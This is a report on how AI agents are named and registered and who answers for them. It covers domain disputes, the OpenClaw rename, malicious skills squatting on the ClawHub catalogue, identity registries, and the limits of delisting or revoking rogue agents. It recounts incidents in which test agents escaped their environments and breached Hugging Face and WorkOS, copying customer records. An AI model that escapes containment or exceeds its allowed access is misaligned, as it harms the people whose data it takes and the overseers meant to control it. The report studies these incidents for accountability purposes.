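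Most disputes are about the other two conditions. A holder can defend the name by showing that they used it for a genuine business before they heard of the dispute, that people commonly know them by it, or that they use it fairly and without commercial gain. Signs of bad faith include registering a name mainly to sell it to the trademark owner at a profit, or using it to attract people who think the site belongs to that owner.

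A complaint about one to five names costs $1,500 if one panellist decides it. The holder has 20 days to respond, with an extra four on request, and the case normally takes about two months. If the complainant wins, the registrar cancels the name or transfers it. The panel can't award money, and Mondaq's *ICANN Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* notes that a complainant who wants damages has to sue under the 1999 statute. Either side can also take the dispute to court before or after the panel's decision.

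WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain name disputes in 2025, up from 6,168 the year before, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). That total includes cases under policies for country domains that are similar to the UDRP. Domain Name Wire's *UDRP cybersquatting decisions fall in 2025* (2026) reports that the law firm GigaLaw counted 8,476 UDRP decisions across all five providers, down 0.9 percent. WIPO's caseload could rise while decisions fell because GigaLaw left out cases that the parties settled or dropped. In one of WIPO's 2025 cases, a fraudster had used a domain name to try to divert nearly $800,000 to a false bank account.

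### Does the UDRP favour trademark owners?

Complainants win more than 90% of the domain name cases that WIPO panels decide. That rate alone doesn't show bias, because trademark owners can choose to bring only strong cases and many cybersquatters never respond.

In *Fair.com?* (2001), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist compared more than 3,000 decisions according to who had chosen the panel. The provider picks the panellist in a single-member case, but each side has a say in choosing a three-member panel. Complainants won 83 percent of the single-member cases and 60 percent of the three-member cases. Geist suspected that providers were competing for business by giving cases to panellists who sided with trademark owners, because the complainant chooses the provider. Complainants won only 63 percent of cases at one provider, eResolution, which closed later in 2001.

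The International Trademark Association, which represents trademark owners, argued in a 2002 rebuttal that uncontested cases explained much of the gap. A holder who never responds can't ask for a larger panel, so single panellists decide most of these easy wins. This is a serious problem for Geist's comparison, and removing the uncontested cases wouldn't fully solve it. A holder who asks for three panellists normally has to pay half of the larger fee, and holders with good defences are more likely to think that worthwhile.

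His point about incentives doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Complainants choose the provider and holders don't, so a provider that regularly disappointed complainants would lose customers. An agent registry could avoid this incentive by assigning cases to providers at random.

Some trademark owners also use the UDRP in bad faith to take a name they have no right to, which is called reverse domain name hijacking. CircleID's *Older Than the Trademark* describes three decisions from 2026 in which panels found reverse hijacking by complainants who sought domains registered before their trademark rights existed. Isenberg (2025), in *2025 Q2 Domain Dispute Digest*, reported such findings in only 1.3 percent of decisions that quarter. The true rate of abuse may be higher, because a holder who gives up or can't afford a lawyer is less likely to expose a weak complaint. Panels can't fine complainants,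 who therefore risk little more than their filing fee and some embarrassment.

### .amazon and the new brand domains

The UDRP deals with names inside a top-level domain, but the dispute over .amazon was about the top-level domain itself. The opponents were governments with no trademark to rely on.

Amazon applied for .amazon in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected that the word belonged to a region and its people, and that one company shouldn't control it. ICANN's rules protected a list of geographic names, but "Amazon" wasn't on it. ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee still advised against the application in 2013, and ICANN's board rejected it in 2014. Amazon requested an independent review. In 2017 the review panel ruled that the board had deferred to the governments without working out its own reasons, and told the board to reconsider.

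Amazon then negotiated with the eight countries of the Amazon region. It offered to set aside names important to local cultures, and at one point offered free Kindles, but the two sides never reached an agreement. ICANN let the application proceed in 2019, and .amazon entered the root in 2020, eight years after Amazon applied. Amazon's trademarks didn't settle the dispute, because owning a trademark for online shopping doesn't determine who should have the only .amazon in the world.

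This year's applications raise both kinds of dispute. Anthropic applied only for .anthropic and .claude, according to CircleID. OpenAI wants .openai, .chatgpt and .codex as well as generic words such as .mcp and .skill. ICANN allows a trademark owner to keep a matching domain for its own use. If Anthropic did that with .claude, cybersquatters couldn't get .claude names, and people could be confident that any agent with one had Anthropic's approval.

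Generic words are different because trademark law doesn't usually let one company own the ordinary word for a kind of product, which its competitors need too. But OpenAI could win .skill without a trademark, which would give it a kind of control over the word that it couldn't get under trademark law. Google's application for .gemini falls in between, because Gemini is a trademark that Google shares with other companies. The cryptocurrency exchange Gemini could file a legal rights objection, but it would have to show more than earlier use of the name.

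### How Clawdbot became OpenClaw

The best-known dispute so far over an agent's name never reached a court or a UDRP panel. In November 2025 Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. He called it Clawd, and later Clawdbot, as a pun on Anthropic's Claude. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that Anthropic asked him to rename it to avoid confusion. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later.

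Accounts differ on how much pressure Anthropic applied. In the OpenClaw announcement, Steinberger wrote that Anthropic's lawyers had "politely asked us to reconsider" and called this fair enough. Drew's *Why OpenClaw FKA Clawdbot Matters* describes "legal threats". Briefly's *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic 'forced' him to rename the viral AI agent* quotes posts in which Steinberger said that the change wasn't his decision and that he wasn't allowed to use "Clawbot" either. Days earlier, he had said on a podcast that he had checked for a trademark and found none. But a search for the exact spelling isn't enough, because a trademark owner can object to a name that only sounds like its own.

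Anthropic had a reasonable case, since the product was an AI agent and the pun worked only if people thought of Claude. Steinberger could have replied that he was already running a genuine project before anyone complained. Nobody ruled on either argument, and a volunteer project has little reason to spend money on getting a ruling.

The sudden change also helped impostors. According to the project history in the OpenClaw documentation, bots took the project's old X handle within seconds and posted a cryptocurrency address there. Steinberger then renamed his personal GitHub account by mistake, and someone took the old name within minutes. IBTimes UK's *Moltbot Is Here* quotes his warning about "20 scam variations" of the new handle. Malwarebytes' *Clawdbot's rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* (2026) found lookalike domains and a copy of the project's code within days. The copied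 code was clean, but Malwarebytes thought someone might be preparing to add malware once people trusted it.

Steinberger was more careful the second time. He searched for trademarks and bought domains before the announcement. According to Lyall's *Goodbye Moltbot*, he also checked that OpenAI had no objection.

A UDRP case over a Clawdbot domain would have taken about two months, roughly as long as the project had existed. But the holder would have kept the name until the decision, and a successful complaint would normally have transferred it directly to Anthropic, without leaving it free for a stranger to take. Agent registries could provide the same protection more quickly by refusing to reissue a name for some months after its holder gives it up. Programs that still had the old name in their settings would then get an error rather than possibly reaching a scammer.

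### Squatting in agent and tool catalogues

OpenClaw users add abilities to their agents by installing skills, which are packages of instructions and code. Many come from ClawHub, the project's public catalogue. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that more than 230 harmful skills posing as legitimate tools appeared on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February, the same week as the renaming.

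The security company Koi then checked the whole catalogue, and its *ClawHavoc* (2026) found 341 malicious skills out of 2,857, or about 12 percent. By 16 February Koi had found 824, but the catalogue had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the share had fallen below 8 percent. Koi has an interest in the subject because it sells protection against such software, but it published the names of the original 341.

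Trademark rules would have helped little with those names. Koi counted 29 skills that imitated ClawHub's own name, such as "clawwhub", which is ordinary squatting. Another 57 posed as YouTube tools. But an honest developer can generally call a tool "youtube-summarize" if it summarises YouTube videos, because the word describes what the tool works with. A panel that looked only at the names couldn't tell the honest tools from the malware. Other malicious skills had names like "wallet-tracker", which don't involve anyone's trademark.

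Catalogues of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, have similar problems. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, studied 67,057 servers from six public catalogues. On the package store npm, they found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6 percent of these groups, different developers maintained the packages. Most of these developers may be honest, since anyone can write a connector for the same product, but users have no easy way to tell which package is official.

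Li and Gao also found 516 listings that pointed to GitHub account names that somebody else could register. The original owners had deleted or renamed the accounts, and the catalogues had not updated the listings. A stranger who claimed one of these names could take over the listing without imitating anyone.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to the lack of compulsory review in the main skill marketplaces, and notes that removing a malicious skill from a marketplace leaves existing copies elsewhere. Case-by-case complaints can't keep up with this or with malicious domain names. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) found 114,034 attack domains that contained a brand name. The count is somewhat too high because it includes any name containing "logi", for Logitech, and so presumably many that just contain "login". But challenging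 them all, at five names per complaint, would take nearly 23,000 UDRP cases and about $34 million in fees.

### An agent called claude-bookings.agent

Criminals already use the names of AI assistants in this way. Sophos' *Donuts and Beagles* describes a fake Claude website, on a domain containing "claude-pro", that offered visitors malware. Suppose .agent has opened, a stranger registers claude-bookings.agent for an agent that books hotels, and Anthropic complains under the UDRP.

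Anthropic would almost certainly meet the first condition, because its trademark is easy to recognise in the name. The rest depends on who the stranger is:

- **A fraudster** takes deposits for hotel rooms that don't exist. They have no legitimate interest in the name and are using Anthropic's reputation to attract victims. Anthropic wins.
- **Claude Martin** has run a travel agency called Claude Bookings since 2005. People know the business by that name, and it is older than Anthropic's assistant. Anthropic loses, and a panel might even find reverse hijacking.
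- **A developer** built the agent with Anthropic's model and says so. UDRP panels let resellers use a trademark in a domain name if they really sell the trademarked product, sell nothing else under that name and are open about their relationship with its owner. But this developer sells hotel bookings, not Claude, so the defence is shaky. A name like bookings-with-claude.agent might be a little safer.

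The domain ending could also count against the developer. WIPO reports that in a 2025 case, a panel gave weight to the holder's choice of .ai because those letters were part of the complainant's trademark. A panel could similarly reason that someone who registers claude.agent is thinking of the AI assistant and not of a person called Claude.

If the fraudster had used claude.bookings.example, Anthropic would have a harder time. The UDRP generally covers the name that a customer registers, here bookings.example, and not the names they create beneath it. Anthropic would have to sue or persuade the web host to act. Most of the DNS-based designs encourage companies to create their agents' names beneath a registered name in this way.

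### Names outside the UDRP

*AI Trust & Governance With DNS* (Williams, 2026) lists the UDRP among the reasons to name agents through the DNS, calling it an "accepted universal domain takedown process". That description is too generous, because the UDRP handles only trademark complaints and takes weeks. But other naming systems often have nothing comparable.

In the MCP Registry, the fraudster could publish a server called claude-bookings under their own GitHub username. The registry checks the username but not the "claude" that comes after it. No registrar's contract applies, so the dispute would depend on the policies of the registry and GitHub. This could be faster than the UDRP, since a maintainer can delete an entry in minutes. Claude Martin would be worse off, though, because the maintainer might never ask for his side, and he couldn't count on an independent panel.

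Names in a company's private catalogue may cause no dispute. If a hotel chain labels an agent "Claude bookings" in Microsoft's Entra, only its own staff will see the label, and trademark law is mainly about what customers see.

Disputes over names are hardest to resolve on a blockchain. Under ERC-8004, anyone can give an agent the name Claude, and no operator can transfer the entry to Anthropic. A court could order the holder to change it, but Anthropic would have to find the holder first. Suing the name itself, as the 1999 statute allows, probably wouldn't work. The statute defines a domain name as part of an internet address assigned by a registrar, registry or similar authority, and a blockchain entry may not have been assigned by one. Anthropic might do better to ask popular search services to hide the agent.

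ERC-8004 gives cybersquatters less to sell because it doesn't require names to be unique. A stranger who registers an agent as Claude can't stop Anthropic from registering its own Claude, so Anthropic has no need to buy the name. The stranger can still impersonate Anthropic, and customers can avoid being fooled only if their software checks who is behind each entry. Blockchain systems with unique names are open to both cybersquatting and impersonation.

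Owning a blockchain name doesn't help someone keep a matching domain, either. WIPO reports that in another 2025 case, a domain's holder said it was connected to a blockchain token project, and the panel dismissed this as irrelevant.

Registries outside ICANN's system can adopt a similar procedure. Country domains aren't bound by the UDRP, yet WIPO now handles disputes for 87 of them because their managers chose to take part. The operator of an agent catalogue could commit to such a procedure in its terms and apply it to every part of a name. This would be harder for a blockchain registry, because its code would have to let an arbitrator move an entry against the holder's will, which many people use blockchains to prevent.

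### Can a program be confused?

Trademark cases usually depend on whether ordinary customers are likely to be confused about who is behind a product. Judges consider how similar two names look and sound, and how much care a buyer would take. It isn't clear how this test applies when a program reads the name and the buyer never sees it.

Some programs can't be confused by similar names. A travel agent program that accepts only a particular key or an exact address, for example, won't mistake "c1aude" for "claude". A language model that chooses tools by reading their names and descriptions can be confused. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that an agent may try to install a skill under a name it made up. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites earlier research on voice assistants, in which speech-recognition errors could send users to an attacker's skill, even though its name might look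 quite different in writing from the one they said.

One of the UDRP's examples of bad faith is attracting "Internet users" by creating a likelihood of confusion, and a holder could argue that a program isn't a user. This argument would probably fail, because the list of examples isn't exhaustive and most agents act for a person, whose money goes to the wrong company if the agent is misled.

In *Brookfield v. West Coast* (1999), the Ninth Circuit barred a video rental chain from putting a competitor's trademark in its website's metatags, hidden text that search engines read. Customers who arrived at the site would have realised who ran it, but the court objected to using the trademark to divert them there. If that reasoning applies to agents, misleading a program to reach its user can infringe a trademark.

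The same court was more lenient in *Multi Time Machine v. Amazon* (2015). Amazon didn't sell the watches customers were searching for, so it showed them other brands. The court found confusion unlikely because Amazon had labelled the alternatives clearly and a reasonable shopper would read the labels. This defence is weaker if an agent makes the purchase on its own, since its user may not see a label until the receipt arrives.

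A rule that treated every mistake by an agent as confusion would go too far. If a badly made agent mixed up Delta Air Lines and Delta Faucet, the faucet company wouldn't have done anything wrong. Courts could ask whether a reasonably good agent would make the mistake, much as they now ask about a reasonable shopper.

Trademark owners often use surveys to prove confusion. To test whether agents confuse two names, they could run the leading assistants thousands of times and count how often each one picked the wrong company. This would be cheaper than a survey and easier to repeat, but the two sides would argue about which assistants and instructions to use. An update to an assistant could also change the result before trial.

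## Can a registry show who answers for an agent?

A trademark dispute starts with a registered name, but the victim of a harmful agent may have no such name to start from. In October 2026 an AI agent copied customer records from WorkOS, which sells login systems to software companies, and WorkOS learned whose agent it was only when a security researcher came forward.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had faced a similar problem in July. It detected an intrusion by AI agents but didn't know at first that OpenAI's models were responsible.

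### How the victims found out

The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026).

| Victim | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–12 July | Agents gain access to several internal systems |
| Hugging Face | 16 July | The company announces the intrusion without being able to name an owner |
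| Hugging Face | 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation there |
| Hugging Face | 20 July | OpenAI connects its own models to the intrusion |
| Hugging Face | 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible |
| WorkOS | 25 October | An agent first gains access to an internal tool |
| WorkOS | 30 October | The agent copies records in bulk; WorkOS notices and cuts off access |
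| WorkOS | 2 November | WorkOS announces the breach and begins telling customers |
| WorkOS | 3–5 November | The researcher gets in touch and supplies evidence |
| WorkOS | 6 November | WorkOS announces that the agent had escaped from the researcher's tests |

Hugging Face and WorkOS both had plenty of evidence about what the agents had done. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but couldn't tell which model was behind them. In its first announcement, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS could identify the type of software involved but not its owner. Two days later, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) listed the WorkOS incident among a series of hacks, and readers had no way to know that it was a test gone wrong.

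Finding the owner let WorkOS ask what had happened to the records. The researcher confirmed having deleted them without sharing them with anyone. An independent forensics firm also matched the researcher's timestamps and request details against WorkOS's logs.

In both cases the owner came forward within a week of the victim's announcement. A criminal wouldn't have, and an embarrassed company might not have either. Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, suggested in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that some companies may not have been as forthcoming.

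### What a registry would have changed

A registry would probably have changed very little in either case. The agents were supposed to stay inside test environments, so their owners had no reason to list them in a public registry. Even if they had been listed, the registry would have helped only if the agents attached their names to their requests. A rule against dealing with unnamed agents wouldn't have helped much at WorkOS either, because the company never meant outsiders to use the tool.

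WorkOS confirmed who was responsible by comparing the victim's logs with the owner's records. Requiring owners to keep such records, and to check them whenever a victim publishes details of an attack, might therefore have been more useful than a registered name. A registry could support this by holding emergency contacts for organisations that test powerful agents.

Registration helps most when an agent presents its own name. Suppose the payment agent at payments.example.com overcharges a traveller. If the agent signed its messages, the traveller can show which agent was involved and use the registry's record to find an accountable party. DNSid, for example, identifies that party by a domain. The traveller then knows where to complain, if the record is accurate.

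The company may still struggle to work out which of its employees or systems was at fault. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, reports surveys in which 43 percent of organisations ran agents on shared accounts and 31 percent let agents use a person's identity. The surveys were vendor-sponsored and used different methods, so these figures are only a rough guide.

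An agent that presents no name gives the victim nothing to look up. Registration helps in this case only if services refuse unnamed agents, which would be very disruptive at present. Stojan cites figures from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. The company classified 77.4 percent of agent sessions as legitimate, but 97.7 percent of those carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. At those rates, a website that required verified identity would turn away about 756 of the 774 legitimate sessions in every 1,000 to keep out at most 226 others.

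The website would also have to recognise which visitors are agents. Many agents can use an ordinary web page as a person does, and one could avoid the check by posing as a human user.

If an agent presents a stolen name, the registry's record leads to an innocent party. Copying the name alone shouldn't work, since the thief can't answer a challenge without the matching private key. A thief who has the key, or who has hijacked the real agent, will pass it. The record still gives investigators somewhere to start, and the real owner can revoke the key. But a victim who trusted the registry completely might accuse the wrong company, much as a speeding fine can go to the owner of a car whose number plates were cloned.

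### What an agent's ID would contain

Before most of today's agent registries existed, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of a system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Such an ID is much more specific than a company name or even a domain name. Two sessions of the same assistant can behave very differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them.

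An ID would consist of a unique identifier and a set of attributes. The company running the system could start with attributes that describe the system, list its known incidents, and link to any agents that created it or that it created. Chan and colleagues give the example of a scammer whose agent creates several helper agents and has each make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company records each helper's ID, and police follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

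They admit that police could often reach the same person by tracing internet addresses, so an ID might only save time. The scammer could also run the agents on their own computer and leave the IDs out. IDs would then help only if the telephone company refused service to agents without them.

Different people would see different parts of an ID. The other party to a transaction might see safety certificates, while only government authorities could see the user's identity. Selective access is hard to maintain because anyone who obtains the information can pass it on.

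*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent's ID from identity binding, which means checking who a person or company is and linking that identity to the agent or its actions. The identity doesn't have to be published. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it when necessary, as internet providers do with customers' details in criminal investigations.

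ANS collects less about the owner than either proposal would. In the April draft by Courtney and colleagues, the registry operator assigns a ProviderID to whoever controls the agent's domain, even if someone else wrote the agent's software. The ProviderID has meaning only within that registry. If a platform registers an agent for a customer, the ProviderID identifies the platform, and an optional Legal Entity Identifier can identify the customer. If that field is left blank, a victim might be able to identify only the platform.

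The table compares these designs with a compulsory registry that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have proposed.

| Design | What the record holds | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| IDs for AI systems | Identifier, system description, past incidents, links to related agents | Parties dealing with the agent; sensitive parts only for authorities |
| Identity binding | A verified person or company linked to the agent or its actions | Possibly only an intermediary, until someone has grounds to ask |
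| ANS, April draft | Domain, software version, ProviderID, perhaps a Legal Entity Identifier | Anyone can read registration events in the log |
| Compulsory registry | Owner, public keys and limits on what each agent may do | Parties can check keys and limits; investigators can obtain the owner's identity |

### Compulsory registration

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, has argued for several forms of registration. In a 2023 article for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy think tank, she and two co-authors proposed a register of large AI models. Only developers would have to register, but using an unregistered model would be unlawful, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. Her proposals in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) also cover registering and identifying autonomous agents.

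Hadfield, Dan Hendrycks and a co-author cited the Hugging Face breach in AI Frontiers, an online publication, to argue for IDs that link an agent's actions to registered records of its identity and of the person or organisation it acts for. Investigators eventually traced the agents in that breach to OpenAI, but the next attacker may hide more carefully, or an AI system might run on poorly monitored computers with nobody in charge of it. The worry is reasonable, though a careful attacker's agents and a system with nobody in charge are both especially unlikely to carry a valid ID.

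*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) addresses that problem more directly by proposing duties for both sides of a transaction. Agents that take significant actions would have to act through an "A-corp", a registered company that people own and AI agents run. Businesses would have to check an agent's credentials before dealing with it, as banks check their customers.

The registry could also publish limits on each agent's authority. If an agent could commit its company to no more than $10,000, for example, a larger purchase would fail the check. Arbel and colleagues expect the check to take milliseconds. In an ordinary purchase, the seller wouldn't need to learn who owned the A-corp. They compare this to a card payment, where the shop checks that the card is valid and only the bank knows more about its holder. Elsewhere they describe A-corps as publicly tying agents' actions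 to known humans, which doesn't fit well with the card analogy.

There are good reasons not to rely on voluntary registration. A pedestrian hit by an automated vehicle has no chance to check its credentials first. Some agents will give false identities. A money launderer doesn't want the other party's identity on record, and many honest businesses would rather not pay for checks that might drive away customers.

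The penalties would have to be severe, and Arbel and colleagues suggest making a business jointly liable if it fails to check. That would push companies to take part, but it could be harsh on a small shop that mistook an agent for a person. They also suggest a lighter version that would apply only in high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, takes a gentler approach in *Agents, Inc*, which draws on company registration and similar systems. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), his basic level of registration gives an agent only a unique identifier. The standard level adds the agent's purpose, the party responsible for deploying it, the data it may use and how independently it can act. In return, that party gets some legal protection, which gives honest companies a reason to register but won't matter to a swindler who never expects to appear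 in court.

Even if a registry identifies an agent's owner, the owner may not be legally liable for what the agent does. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh consider registering every agent to a person or company that answers for all its actions. They point out that the law rarely holds people liable for things they couldn't foresee or prevent. An employer, for instance, is usually responsible only for what an employee does within their authority, and it's unclear what authority someone gives an agent by telling it to make $1 million. Legislators would probably have to write new liability rules as well as set up a registry.

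### What happened with WHOIS

Compulsory registration has already been tried with domain names. For decades, ICANN's rules and earlier ones required anyone who registered a .com name to provide contact details, which anyone could look up in a directory called WHOIS. Lawyers used it to find cybersquatters, and security researchers to connect domains run by the same criminal. WHOIS also exposed home addresses to spammers and stalkers.

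The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2005 that 2.3 million domain names in .com, .org and .net, about 5 percent, had obviously false contact details, such as a telephone number made up entirely of nines. Another 1.6 million had incomplete details. The office reported 45 of the faulty records to ICANN, but only 11 holders had corrected theirs a month later.

This count missed false details that looked plausible. In 2010 NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, tried on ICANN's behalf to find the people behind a sample of about 1,400 domains. Only 23 percent of records met its strict standard for full accuracy, which required researchers to link the named person to the address and get that person to confirm holding the domain. A record could fail just because the holder had moved house, but a victim needs close to this level of confirmation in order to sue.

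In 2013, ICANN tightened its contract with registrars, requiring them to confirm that either an email address or a telephone number worked. By 2018, ICANN found in its own checks that 98 percent of records had at least one working email address or telephone number. Working contact details were useful for reporting a broken website, but a fraudster can answer email under any name. ICANN had also planned to check identities but never did.

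In a study for ICANN, Richard Clayton and Tony Mansfield compared domains used for harmful purposes with ordinary ones. Some people with harmful domains used privacy services, which put their own details in the directory in place of the customer's, and others gave false details. Investigators generally couldn't reach either group. Many lawful businesses and individuals also used privacy services, so a ban would have exposed their details, while criminals would have switched to false names.

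Denmark's experience suggests that checking people's identity before they register a name works much better than asking them to fill in a form. In 2017 the registry for the country's .dk domain began to require proof of identity, using the national digital ID for Danish residents. The share of .dk web shops suspected of selling counterfeits fell from nearly 7 percent to well under 1 percent in about two years. However, some sellers presumably moved to other domains, and most countries have no digital ID that nearly every adult uses.

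### The 2018 redactions

ICANN adopted emergency rules on 17 May 2018, eight days before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The rules let registrars remove people's names, street addresses, email addresses and telephone numbers from the public record. Registrars still had to collect these details, provide a way to contact the holder, such as a web form, and consider requests from people with a legitimate reason to see what had been removed.

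Many registrars hid more data than the law required. GDPR protects people, not companies, but telling them apart costs money, and a mistake could bring a large fine. The consulting firm Interisle estimated in 2021 that the public record no longer identified the holders of 86.5 percent of generic domains, including those behind privacy services. It thought registrars and registry operators had redacted perhaps five times as many records as GDPR required.

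An investigator who wanted a name now had to ask the registrar, and each registrar had its own procedure. In November 2023 ICANN opened a trial service that forwards requests to registrars that choose to take part, but they still decide whether to disclose anything. Under ICANN's permanent policy, in force since August 2025, registrars normally have 30 days to answer. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive sets a stricter limit of 72 hours for lawful and justified requests. It also requires member states to make registries and registrars verify the data they collect.

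These time limits would matter for agents. If WorkOS had found a registered name on 30 October and asked for its owner that day, a registrar could have taken until 29 November to answer. In fact, the researcher came forward within six days. If fraudsters move money through several accounts in an hour, even 72 hours may be too long.

### Keeping the owner's identity in confidence

People may have good reasons to run an agent without publishing their names, such as looking for help with an illness or collecting evidence of an employer's wrongdoing. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers, and conclude that identity binding won't suit every use.

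A permanent ID can reveal a lot about an agent's user, even without a name. Chan, Kolt and colleagues compare it to the cookies that advertisers use to follow people between websites. Businesses that saw the same ID could combine their records and learn where the user shops, travels and banks. An agent could avoid some of this by using a different ID with each business, with only the registry able to connect them. But the registry would then hold all the sensitive information, and a hacker or an overreaching government could try to take it.

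The best compromise is probably for the registry to keep identities confidential and disclose them on lawful request, but experience with WHOIS suggests some conditions. The registry has to check the identity before it seals the record, or a court order will uncover only a false name. It also needs a deadline for answering urgent requests and rules on who can make them. Letting registrants challenge a request before disclosure makes it harder for a company to unmask a critic with a flimsy complaint.

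The organisation doing the checks needs supervision too. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. One study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than sites without its certificate. Dyson's compulsory insurance would give an insurer a reason to check carefully, but a registry that only sells names has no such incentive.

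Not every agent needs the same treatment. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend only limited trials of IDs, focused on uses such as large payments and contacting people. Services could slow down an unnamed agent instead of banning it. A program could then check the weather anonymously but would need an ID to move $50,000.

### What the law requires now

Neither the EU nor the US federal government has a general rule requiring agents to carry a name or owners to register them. People harmed by an agent mostly rely on older law. In the United States, for example, they can sue an unknown defendant and ask the court to order an internet provider or web host to identify its customer. Banks already have to know whose account an agent is using.

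Courtney and colleagues present the law as further along than this. They write in their draft that Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires "transparency and identity disclosure" for AI systems that interact with people, and that regulators are moving towards mandatory verifiable identity for agents. Article 50 does require transparency, but it doesn't require identity disclosure.

Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to design those systems so that people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious. A hotel's booking assistant could satisfy that by telling a guest that it is an AI. It wouldn't have to state or prove which agent it was or who owned it. When two agents deal with each other, there may be no person to inform. The rest of the article, which covers matters such as labelling deepfakes and telling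 people about emotion recognition, doesn't require verifiable agent identities either. Chan, Kolt and colleagues read the provision correctly in 2024 when they noted that someone who knows they are dealing with an AI system may still not know which one.

California has a similar rule for bots that try to sell something or influence a vote. The operator can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot, again without giving a name.

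The AI Act provides for a register of some high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and providers have to enter their names and contact details. But *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that this record isn't tied to what a system does once it is running, and that most agents probably fall outside the high-risk list. An entry for a recruitment product wouldn't tell a victim which customer's copy caused the harm.

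Official work in the United States is at an earlier stage. In early 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for public comments on securing agents. Courtney and colleagues cite this as a second sign of mandatory identity, but a request for comments doesn't commit the agency to anything. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five other national cybersecurity agencies published joint guidance on agents, according to HCAMag's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing*. The guidance advises organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, which would limit the damage but wouldn't help identify a stranger's agent.

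A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether agent identity systems would work at scale. NIST's identity project is starting with agents inside enterprises, so it wouldn't yet help a victim like WorkOS, whose records an outsider's agent copied.

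## Can a registry stop a rogue agent?

The victim of a harmful agent usually wants it stopped before anyone works out who should pay. A rogue agent here is one that acts against its accountable party's wishes or has nobody in charge of it. A swindler's agent isn't rogue in this sense, because it does what its owner wants, but a registry would use much the same tools against it.

Suppose the payment agent at payments.example.com starts sending its company's money to the wrong suppliers, and the company's staff can't stop it. Registries and the businesses around them could drop the agent from search results, suspend its domain, revoke its certificate or warn the programs that deal with it. These steps make it harder for others to find or trust the agent, but they don't stop the program, which runs on a computer the registry doesn't control. It can keep sending requests, and services that don't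 check names will keep answering them.

### How fast each removal works

Delisting is the mildest step. Courtney and colleagues call it suppression in the April draft of ANS and make it reversible. Independent monitors compare an agent's live DNS records and description file with what the registry operator logged. The operator may not act on one monitor's report alone. Once enough monitors agree on a mismatch and the operator confirms it, the operator publishes a suppression event, and search services that follow its feed drop the agent.

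The draft aims to publish each event to the log in under half a second, but monitors have up to 24 hours to notice a changed DNS record. Monitors also look only for mismatches between an agent and its record, so they would not flag an agent that pays the wrong suppliers from its registered address with an unaltered description. The draft leaves conduct to separate reputation services and gives the operator no procedure for suppressing such an agent.

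Programs that have saved the agent's name can keep using it after a delisting, but suspending the domain cuts off most of them. The registrar or the operator of .com puts a hold on example.com, which removes the pointer from .com to the company's DNS servers. Resolvers may store that pointer for up to two days, so some customers could still reach the agent long after others had lost access. The suspension would also take down the company's website and email, which could hamper the staff trying to fix the problem.

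*DNS Blocking Revisited*, from ICANN's security committee (SSAC), discusses a related measure in which resolvers refuse to answer queries for a name. The content usually stays online at its original network address. People may also mistake the block for a fault and try insecure ways to fix it. A badly written travel program could respond to a block in a similar way, by switching to a payment agent that nobody has checked.

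Revoking a certificate is more precise, because it can affect payments.example.com without affecting the rest of the company. An ANS agent's two certificates come from different authorities, so both have to act. The target for publishing a revocation of the identity certificate is five minutes. Revocation affects only programs that check for it, and many common programming libraries don't check whether a website's certificate has been revoked unless a developer turns that on. The draft's sample registration lasts from March to October. If the certificates lasted as long, a program that never checked could accept a revoked agent for months. Raskar and colleagues propose credentials that expire within five minutes, which would mostly solve this problem.

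The ANS draft is unclear about who deletes a revoked agent's DNS records. In its example, the registry operator sends the agent's host a list of records to delete, but a table of duties lists deletion as the operator's job. If the host is responsible and does nothing, the records will keep directing programs to the revoked agent.

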